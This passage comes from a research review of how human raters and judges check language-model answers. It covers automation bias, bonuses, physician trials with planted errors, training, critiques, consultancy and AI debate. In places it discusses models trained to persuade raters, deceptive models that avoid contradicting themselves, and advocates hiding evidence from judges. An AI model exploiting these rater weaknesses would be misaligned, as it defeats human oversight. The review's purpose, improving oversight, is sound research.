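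The researchers compared accuracy on 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker had been unsure about. Raters who worked alone were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Raters who saw search results and quotations that the AI had selected were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The bonus made no statistically significant difference in either group.

The bonus may have helped with the harder sentences. On those that the AI fact-checker had misjudged, raters who worked alone scored 61.4% without the bonus and 67.1% with it. They never saw the AI's verdict, so the gain can't come from resisting it. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers made several such comparisons. The scores also count both accepting a wrong sentence and rejecting a right one as errors, so they don't give a false positive rate.

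The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they were still much less accurate than raters who worked alone for the same bonus.

This counts against the account, but the design of the bonus may have weakened its effect. A rater who is right two times in three has about a 35% chance of reaching 80% accuracy if she stops at six ratings. If she does 14, roughly an hour's work in these experiments, her chance falls to about 11%. She could improve her odds more easily by stopping early than by checking harder. A rater who is already right 95% of the time would probably get the bonus anyway. A payment for each correct verdict, as in the maze experiment, gives everyone a reason to check the next answer.

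Beck and colleagues also found no clear effect from a bonus, but theirs had a similar flaw because only the most accurate tenth of participants received it. They did find that people rejected fewer figures when rejecting took extra work, which fits the account better.

Raters also have more at stake than money. One GlobalLogic worker had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she didn't know. She told the Guardian that she had pictured someone who had just been diagnosed, sitting in a car and searching for the information she was editing. Managers also criticised her for taking too long on tasks she was trying to get right. The inequality can include such concerns in L, but then pay alone is not enough to work out how much a rater should check.

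### Not checking, or checking and failing

Suppose that a rater checks a share v of the wrong answers, and that each check finds the error with probability d. If she accepts everything she doesn't check, her false positive rate is

f = 1 − v·d.

If a rater accepts 60% of wrong answers, she may be checking 40% of them and always finding the error, or checking all of them and finding the error 40% of the time. In the first case, paying her to check everything could bring the rate down to zero. In the second, she already checks everything, so more money would help only if it paid for better checks.

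In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers accepted more wrong programs after the model's training, even though they were paid for accuracy and spent just as long checking. This shows that the second case occurs, at least in part. Paid research has also failed to expose errors in some oversight experiments.

Researchers need more than a false positive rate to tell the two cases apart.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves unclear |
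|---|---|---|
| Record which sources raters open and which tests they run | Whether they looked for evidence | Whether they understood it |
| Record only the time they take | Whether they had time to check | Whether they spent it checking or rereading |
| Randomly vary the pay for each correct verdict | Whether more pay reduces errors | Whether a lack of effect means too small a bonus or too little skill |
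| Put the decisive evidence beside the answer | Whether raters recognise the error once they have the evidence | Whether they would have found the evidence themselves |
| Plant obvious errors among subtle ones | Whether raters catch what even a quick check reveals | Whether they checked the subtle ones properly |

The maze with the blue path placed the evidence beside the answer. Once people could see where the AI had gone wrong, they stopped accepting its mistakes, so their earlier errors probably came from the effort of tracing the path. If a rater has the decisive paragraph in front of her and still accepts a false summary, her error has a different cause, and higher pay is unlikely to fix it.

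Beck and colleagues' participants caught far more of the simple slips than of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. The same people worked for the same pay, so general carelessness can't account for the gap. But the gap doesn't show that they couldn't learn the rules. Some may have decided that learning them would take too long for the money, which would be a failure to check even though they had looked at the figure. Researchers could give some participants a short explanation of the relevant rule, pay others more for each correct verdict, and do both for a third group. If the explanation helped and the money didn't, lack of knowledge would better account for the missed errors. If the money alone was enough, the participants were already able to find them.

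## Do the conditions that change automation bias in pilots and doctors also change it in raters?

Some of these conditions also seem to change automation bias in raters, but most of the evidence comes from people who used a language model's answers as advice. People using advice have their own problem to solve and can ignore the model, while raters have to judge what it wrote. Beck and colleagues' experiment is the closest to rating work of the studies below, because its crowdworkers approved or rejected figures that supposedly came from an AI.

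### Physicians who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

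Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

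Those averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on these, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that had one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm of a misleading suggestion with the loss of a helpful one, as in the mammogram experiment. The gap isn't a false positive rate, because physicians also lost points if they rejected a wrong diagnosis but couldn't find the right one. The sample was small, and the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

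Another study of physicians used a model's natural errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and judged whether each source supported the answer before keeping or changing their own. They were therefore rating part of the output as well as using it as advice.

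The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these (35%). When CORA was right and the physician was wrong at first, the physician adopted CORA's answer 64% of the time.

Physicians sometimes fail to benefit from good advice too. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's report. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. But the trial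 did not deliberately include wrong advice, and a physician can adopt a conclusion without copying its wording.

### Training and warnings

In the flight simulator, a lesson on automation bias cut commission errors by about a third and left omission errors unchanged. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians who had received 20 hours of training were still prone to automation bias when using a language model. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

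*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) did have an untrained group. Final-year school pupils in Estonia were randomly assigned to read either a short general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The 36 pupils in the analysis then saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use that solution. Half of the solutions were wrong. Pupils who rejected a solution had to solve the puzzle themselves.

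| Group | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction (17 pupils) | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| AI-literacy text (19 pupils) | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The fall in the acceptance of wrong solutions was not statistically significant, but the rise in the rejection of right ones was. Pupils who read the longer text made the right choice about ChatGPT's solution 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The signal detection formulas, applied to the group averages, give a criterion of −0.51 without the lesson and −0.15 with it, so the lesson made pupils less willing to accept solutions, whether right or wrong. Estimated sensitivity (d′) was lower with the lesson (0.37 against 0.73), but the groups are too small to establish a fall.

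The pupils' next choices also suggest that they were acting on suspicion. They rejected a wrong solution 69 times, then chose the right answer from the remaining four options only 22 times (32%), when guessing would give 25%. A rater can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one, but she needs some evidence against it, and many of these pupils apparently had little.

The experiment can't rule out a useful effect, because the margin of error on the difference in wrong solutions accepted is about 20 points either way and the pupils spent only about four minutes on the lesson. Puppart and Aru also excluded five participants who had read the AI-literacy text in under 30 seconds. Excluding careless readers of only that text may have left its group more diligent, which should have made the lesson look better than it was.

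*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that another lesson, which taught students about AI, did improve how they regulated their use of a language model in a science task. That is a broader skill than rejecting the model's wrong answers, so the two results are not directly comparable. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, including one that warned people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Those experiments used simulated AI systems instead of language models, and the warning told people where to be suspicious.

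General warnings to distrust an AI can be ineffective or even harmful. The psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI and deliberately lowered its quality during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the psychologists' research centre, TRR 318.

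Warnings tied to particular cases look more promising. In a second trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light and based on the average judgment of three models from different families. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

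This result doesn't show that the cues undo half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, because the second trial used a different model and gave nobody error-free advice. The researchers also gave both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of a general statement of accuracy from that of a signal about the case at hand. The signal supplies new evidence. If the traffic light is red more often on wrong recommendations than on right ones, it can raise a physician's sensitivity, whereas a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes can only shift her criterion. But physicians may defer to the light, which would make a wrong recommendation with a green light harder to resist.

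### Expertise

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Among the dermatology physicians, the 43 who had finished their specialist training gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA contradicted them, even though 20 of them had practised for at least ten years since.

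Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) compared levels of experience directly in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first alone and then with an estimate from an image-recognition program. The researchers scored reliance from 0, for people who ignored the program's estimate, to 1, for people who adopted it completely. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. At average confidence, that implies a reliance of about 0.65 for the least experienced and 0.47 for the most experienced. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the 0.65 is little more than an extrapolation.

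Even if the trend is real, relying less on the program helps only when it is wrong. Expertise should help a rater mainly by making errors easier to recognise. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Specialists should catch such errors, but the researchers did not compare the crowdworkers with specialists.

Knowing about AI is a different kind of expertise, and the findings on it conflict. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar. But Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that ChatGPT users who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance by more than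 novices did. Both studies compared people whose knowledge of AI already differed, so neither shows what would happen if a developer taught its raters more about AI.

### Workload and time pressure

Pilots and simulator participants monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention. In medicine, a single hard task was enough to make monitoring worse. None of the language-model experiments described here gave people a second task, so they don't test whether competing tasks have the same effect.

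Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with conflicting results on time pressure. When people had little time, they depended more on automation in one experiment and less in the other. Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure themselves by showing participants the same 20 images in two rounds, two weeks apart, with a ten-second countdown on half of the images in each round.

They describe a final estimate as a weighted average,

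F = (1 − w)·I + w·A,

where I is the person's own first estimate, A is the program's, and w is the weight on the program. Their reliance score is a version of w that can't fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference but a small one. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the program's is 40%, her final estimate would be 29.6% without time pressure and 30.8% with it.

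The researchers also counted how often the program misled people. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), a person who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side along with the program. Half of these happened under the countdown and half without it. The countdown seemed to make the mistakes larger. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test that difference statistically.

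Nobody in the study repeated the task without the program. Estimates of this kind vary from one occasion to the next, so in some of the 38 cases the estimate might have crossed the line anyway. A countdown also makes first estimates rougher and therefore poorer predictors of the final ones. That could make the program's weight look larger even if people treated its advice the same way with or without the countdown.

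There is weaker evidence from people who judged text at their own pace. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, pupils who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who took longer over its right solutions rejected more of them (0.35). Beck and colleagues similarly found that crowdworkers who spent more time on the task let fewer wrong figures through and rejected more right ones, though they were more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these times. A pupil may take longer because she already has doubts, so a developer can't infer that a longer time limit would affect judgments in the same way.

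### Reliability and early failures

In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator, people noticed fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Research cited by Beck and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. People also avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall.

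Beck and colleagues found none of this in their crowdworkers, who treated the last seven figures much the same whether the first three had all been right or all wrong, perhaps because many of them did not notice the early errors. When a warning light stays dark during an engine failure, the crew learns that the light is unreliable because they can tell from the engine that it has failed. In the crowdworkers' task, a wrong figure that someone accepted looked like a right one, and the procedure as the researchers describe it included no feedback on people's answers. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people judged each figure on its merits.

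People don't necessarily avoid a very unreliable model either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it usually got their questions wrong. People without AI got 27% of the answers right and were willing to admit ignorance 44% of the time. With the model, these figures fell to 9% and 3%. Some participants had no obvious way to discover how poor the advice was, because most people get these questions wrong on their own.

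Errors were unusually common in these experiments. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, and half of the Estonian pupils' solutions were wrong. A rater who works on a good current model may see dozens of right answers before a wrong one. The classic findings suggest that raters would be less vigilant in that situation, but experiments with so many errors can't test this.

### Accountability

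Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable checked more. None of the language-model experiments described here varied accountability. In the physician trials, for instance, blinded reviewers scored everyone, so there was no less accountable group.

Financial incentives are a poor substitute for accountability, since a person can want a bonus without expecting to answer for her mistakes. In the experiment with Step 3.5 Flash, incentives raised accuracy among people with the model from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people reached without the model.

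Accountability might also affect raters differently from pilots. A pilot is accountable for the flight, while a rater is usually accountable for how well her verdicts match a reference label or another rater's verdict. If those contain the same error as the answer she is rating, accountability gives her a reason to accept it. To test this directly, researchers could tell a randomly chosen group of raters that a specialist will go through their verdicts with them, then compare how many wrong and right answers they and the other raters accept.

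### Attitude and prior trust

People tend to follow automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, according to classic work that Rosbach and colleagues cite. The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since they caught more wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones.

More than half of the crowdworkers in that experiment had never answered the survey on attitudes to AI. They let errors through about as often as the people in the survey who were favourable to AI. Beck and colleagues point out that a developer who advertised the task would normally get this group, so an ordinary pool of US crowdworkers may tend to accept answers. Selecting sceptics would change that, but they would wrongly reject more answers.

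Among the pathologists, people who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the program, although that result was borderline statistically significant. Those who were more confident in their estimates after seeing the program's advice had relied on it more. Their reliance may have caused their confidence, because people feel surer of an answer that matches a machine's advice. A rater's confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that she has checked the answer.

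### How the findings compare

The third column below covers language-model output and advice that people believed came from an AI. The fourth shows how closely each test resembled rating.

| Moderator | Classic finding | Finding with language-model output | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and early failures | People miss more failures when reliability is constant | Three early errors did not change later verdicts | Fairly direct: crowdworkers approved figures, but researchers had written them |
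| Workload | Competing tasks reduce monitoring, and one hard task can be enough | Not tested in the studies above | None |
| Time pressure | Mixed | Slower people accepted fewer wrong and fewer right answers | Weak: nobody assigned the times. The pathology experiment did, but with an image model |
| Accountability | Assigned accountability had no significant effect on pilots | Not tested in the studies above | None |
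| Training | Commission errors fell by a third, omission errors did not | A four-minute lesson led pupils to reject more right answers, with no clear fall in wrong ones accepted | Moderate: pupils accepted or rejected whole solutions, but as advice |
| Warnings | "Verify" on every instruction had no effect | An accuracy figure and case-by-case ratings raised scores by 7.6 points | Indirect: physicians used advice |
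| Expertise | Experience helped radiologists but did not protect them | Dermatology physicians gave up 35% of right answers when the model was wrong | Indirect: advice users, with no comparison between experts and novices |
| Attitude and prior trust | People follow automation they trust more than themselves | Sceptics caught more wrong figures and rejected more right ones | Fairly direct: same crowdworkers, attitudes not assigned |

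### Why the findings may not carry over

The aid in Skitka's experiments could fail in two ways, by missing an event or by giving a wrong instruction, and the student knew which instruments would reveal either failure. A language model can swap two digits, take a figure from the wrong year, misapply a rule or invent a quotation, and each error requires a different check. Learning to look up quotations doesn't help a rater catch a misapplied rule. This may be one reason why general lessons about AI's mistakes make people more suspicious without making them better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

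The model's wrong answers also come with reasons to believe them. When the flight aid gave a wrong instruction, it named a gauge that contradicted it. When CORA gave a wrong answer, it named a source that often seemed to back it up. Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions according to whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer:

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
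|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The physicians were sensible to pay attention to the citations. CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the others. But the paper's percentages imply that 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had a citation that most of those physicians judged supportive. Some of those judgments may have been correct, because a source can be out of date or describe a slightly different patient. In such cases, a rater told to check whether the cited source supports the answer could follow those instructions correctly and still approve a wrong answer.

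The physicians' own judgments defined these groups, and nobody assigned citations at random. A physician already persuaded by an answer may have judged its source more generously, and the wrong answers with plausible sources may have been on harder questions. The 34.8% is also based on 23 decisions. The result is consistent with the idea that a justification weakens resistance, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding a citation. More broadly, *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent generative models make automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

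Raters also rarely find out that they were wrong. A rater with no feedback can judge the model's accuracy only from her own verdicts. If she assumes they are correct, her estimate is the share of answers she approves, q·h + (1 − q)·f in the notation used earlier. Suppose 80% of the answers are right and she accepts 95% of those. She will estimate the model's accuracy at 88% if she also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, and at 92% if she accepts 80% of them.

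The more errors a rater misses, the more reliable the model seems to her, and the less reason she has to check the next answer. The students in the flight simulator instead underrated their aid. Their gauges were always accurate, and each wrong instruction they caught lowered their opinion of the aid. A developer can give raters a similar check by mixing in answers with gold labels and telling them immediately which ones they got wrong. The feedback would have to cover subtle errors as well as obvious ones such as typing mistakes, or raters would learn only that they are good at catching the obvious ones.

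## Do research time, critiques or debate make judges more accurate?

Raters who seldom learn that they have missed an error can't correct themselves through practice, so researchers have looked for ways to help them. Such methods are called scalable oversight when they are used for tasks that people can't easily check. The simplest methods let raters question the model or give them time to look things up. More elaborate ones include written critiques of an answer and debates in which two models argue for opposite answers.

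### Questioning the model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer four-option questions with the help of a chat model that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of school, university and professional exam questions. The others, each with a five-minute limit, came from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used.

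| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who used the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they had scored without it. They reported asking it for separate facts before asking for an answer, and restarting the chat to see whether its answers contradicted each other. On the reading questions, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

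These figures come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because participants had to know less than the model, and these two had scored 84% and 89% without help. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn which techniques worked in a way that raters usually can't.

The participants also accepted some false claims with great confidence. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed. Of those answers, 81% were right and about 16 were wrong.

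Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Accuracy was also lower when they restarted the chat. The same patterns appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, but not in the reading task. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain on MMLU came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

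The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people probably send more messages about harder questions. Longer chats would then go with more errors even if every message helped. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could have produced the result. Let k be the share of questions that a person thinks she can answer, a her accuracy on those questions, and m the model's accuracy on the same ones. On all the others she does exactly as well as the model, so

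accuracy together − accuracy of the model alone = k(a − m).

If people who scored 57% alone were guessing at random whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. If the model was also right on 57% of the questions they knew, the strategy would add 18 points to its score and bring the pair to 76%. The pair actually scored 75%. For the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the observed score, but there people could check the model by searching for its quotations. The model may have been right more often on the questions people knew than on the others, in which case the strategy would have added less.

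The formula also shows why the strategy stops working as models improve. If the model gets 95% of the questions that the person knows, the gain falls from 18 points to two. If she is right on 95% of the questions she feels sure about and the model is right on 97% of them, overruling it lowers the score. On the questions she doesn't know, she accepts every wrong answer, so her false positive rate there is 100% however good the model is.

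### Questions that people can't answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right.

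Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model's direct answers. Half of them had seen arguments for both options before the chat. The other half scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that participants ended up right on 72 (38%) of the 192 occasions when the model's direct answer was wrong, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. On 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. Another 12 involved a slip, prior knowledge, a broken rule or a chat that yielded nothing useful. On the remaining 40, about one in five of the 192, participants exposed the model's error by drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together from several replies.

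These figures imply that participants accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, a d′ of roughly 0.6. They told right answers from wrong ones better than the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, who could not question the model. But the paper warns that a more consistent or deliberately deceptive model might not contradict itself, and then judges could not catch its errors by looking for contradictions.

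### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in their main experiment. They hired 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers saw a written answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI.

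Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written, which they could look up to test its answer. For a translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the verb in each option.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted every answer unread would have scored the same. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggested questions and 74% without them, a difference that was not significant.

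Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with four to six in the main groups. Two of the ten did better than all 106 freelancers who had seen the answers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers made capable people less accurate, but the results are consistent with the idea that seeing an answer moves everyone's accuracy closer to the model's.

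The suggested questions may have been too weak to help. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A model that can't identify the errors in its answer is also poorly equipped to suggest where to look for them.

Doing research raised the freelancers' confidence in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

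A judge who searches for errors and finds none can have good reason to become more confident. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose half of all wrong answers without flagging any right ones. If the search finds nothing, her confidence in the answer should rise to 86%. If it exposes an error, her confidence should drop to zero, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 43%. In general, good evidence weighed correctly lowers average confidence in wrong answers. The freelancers' average went up, so they must have given too much weight to what they found or failed to find. The web pages may also have favoured the wrong answers, in which case the mistake would be due less to bias than to misleading material.

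Pay doesn't seem to explain the result. The last 39 freelancers could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer, a more direct incentive than the bonuses in Jain and colleagues' and Beck and colleagues' studies. They scored 74% to 75%, compared with 72% to 74% for the earlier freelancers, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the researchers also changed the instructions and did not assign people to the two waves at random. It suggests that most of these errors happened because people checked and failed, rather than because they refused to check.

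### Critiques and false alarms

Critiques describe what is wrong with an answer, unlike research suggestions, which give a judge something to look up. Saunders and colleagues (2022) proposed having models criticise their own answers to help human evaluators. Bowman and colleagues describe a repeated version, in which people supervise a model with the help of an assistant that writes critiques, and supervise that assistant in the same way.

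A good critique saves the judge from searching the whole answer for a mistake. But a model asked to find faults can usually produce some, even when the answer is right. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, and the model under review is right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, the critic would object to 80 wrong ones and 135 right ones, so about 63% of its objections would be false alarms.

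A judge who rejected every criticised answer would be 84.5% accurate, which is less accurate than accepting every answer. If she could tell a sound objection from an unsound one 80% of the time, she would reject 64 wrong answers and 27 right ones, and her accuracy would rise to 93.7%. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same judge and critic would reject about 13 wrong answers and 29 right ones.

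A critique can also fail by not mentioning a serious error. The judge may then assume there isn't one, just as the students in the flight simulator assumed nothing was wrong when their aid gave no alert.

The closest human evidence on critiques in these experiments comes from participants who saw GPT-3.5's arguments for both options before they questioned it. One of the two arguments always opposed the model's own answer, so it served as a critique. The chat swayed these participants less, multiplying the odds that they gave the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not reliably better than the other group's 69%.

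Recchia and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit with weak model judges. Hearing an opponent made those judges more accurate when the overseen model was wrong but less accurate when it was right, as one would expect from false alarms. Recchia and colleagues' human participants showed no such drop in accuracy.

### Debate between two advocates

In a debate, two sides have reason to expose each other's mistakes, and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, and it depends on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

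Early tests of debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges who had not read the whole passage one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, both by people who knew the passage. The arguments did not make judges more accurate, but short extracts that people had chosen from the passage did. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges still did about as well with the arguments as without them. Jain and colleagues' raters also became more accurate when they saw selected search results and quotations, so relevant evidence may help more than advocacy.

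Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time.

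| Advocates | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| Models | 78% | 80% |

Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the advocates were human, but the difference was not significant when the advocates were models. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors to consultants hiding the relevant evidence, which an opponent can reveal. The models of 2023 may have been too poor at hiding evidence to mislead judges much as consultants, or too poor at exposing it to help much as opponents.

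Experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) are consistent with this. Recchia and colleagues report that judges in those experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, however, that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same experiments, and that selecting for persuasive debaters helped further. The debaters again had a text that the judges couldn't see. Without such a hidden text, model judges have not consistently done better with debate than when answering directly.

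### Why consultancy is easy to beat

If a consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. No developer would deploy a model that was wrong that often, so debate can beat this baseline and still be no better than trusting a model that is usually right, which is what people would do in practice.

Suppose human debate judges are 84% accurate, as in Michael and colleagues' study, and that their accuracy is the same whichever side is right. If the model under review picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer will be 90% accurate. That is six points better than the debate judges, even though they would accept only 16% of the wrong answers.

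Assigning the wrong answer half the time gives researchers as many wrong answers as right ones to study, and it shows what a deceptive model might achieve. But it doesn't reproduce the situation of most raters, who know that the model is usually right and have to notice when it is wrong.

Open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers, is closer to that situation. The original, stricter definition also requires the developer to train the model to be convincing, as Wen and colleagues in effect did. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Their own two attempts failed to beat the milder version, which omits that training.

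### Debate against prior beliefs

Two recent studies tested whether debate can correct beliefs that human judges already hold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about Covid-19 before and after hearing from AI advocates. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Consultancy did the most harm to judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with their first judgment. Consultancy also tended to raise judges' confidence whether or not they were right. Their confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate.

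Carro and colleagues tested judges on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as "mirror life", and had about half of them start with a false belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. The accuracy of judges who read a debate rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gap between the methods is less clear than these changes suggest. The debate group started below 50% on a two-option question, so random guessing after the debate would have raised its score by almost nine of the 16 points it gained. The percentages also imply only about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference between their final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points.

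Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. In a larger pool from the same study, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to specialists, although only 28% of verdicts met that threshold.

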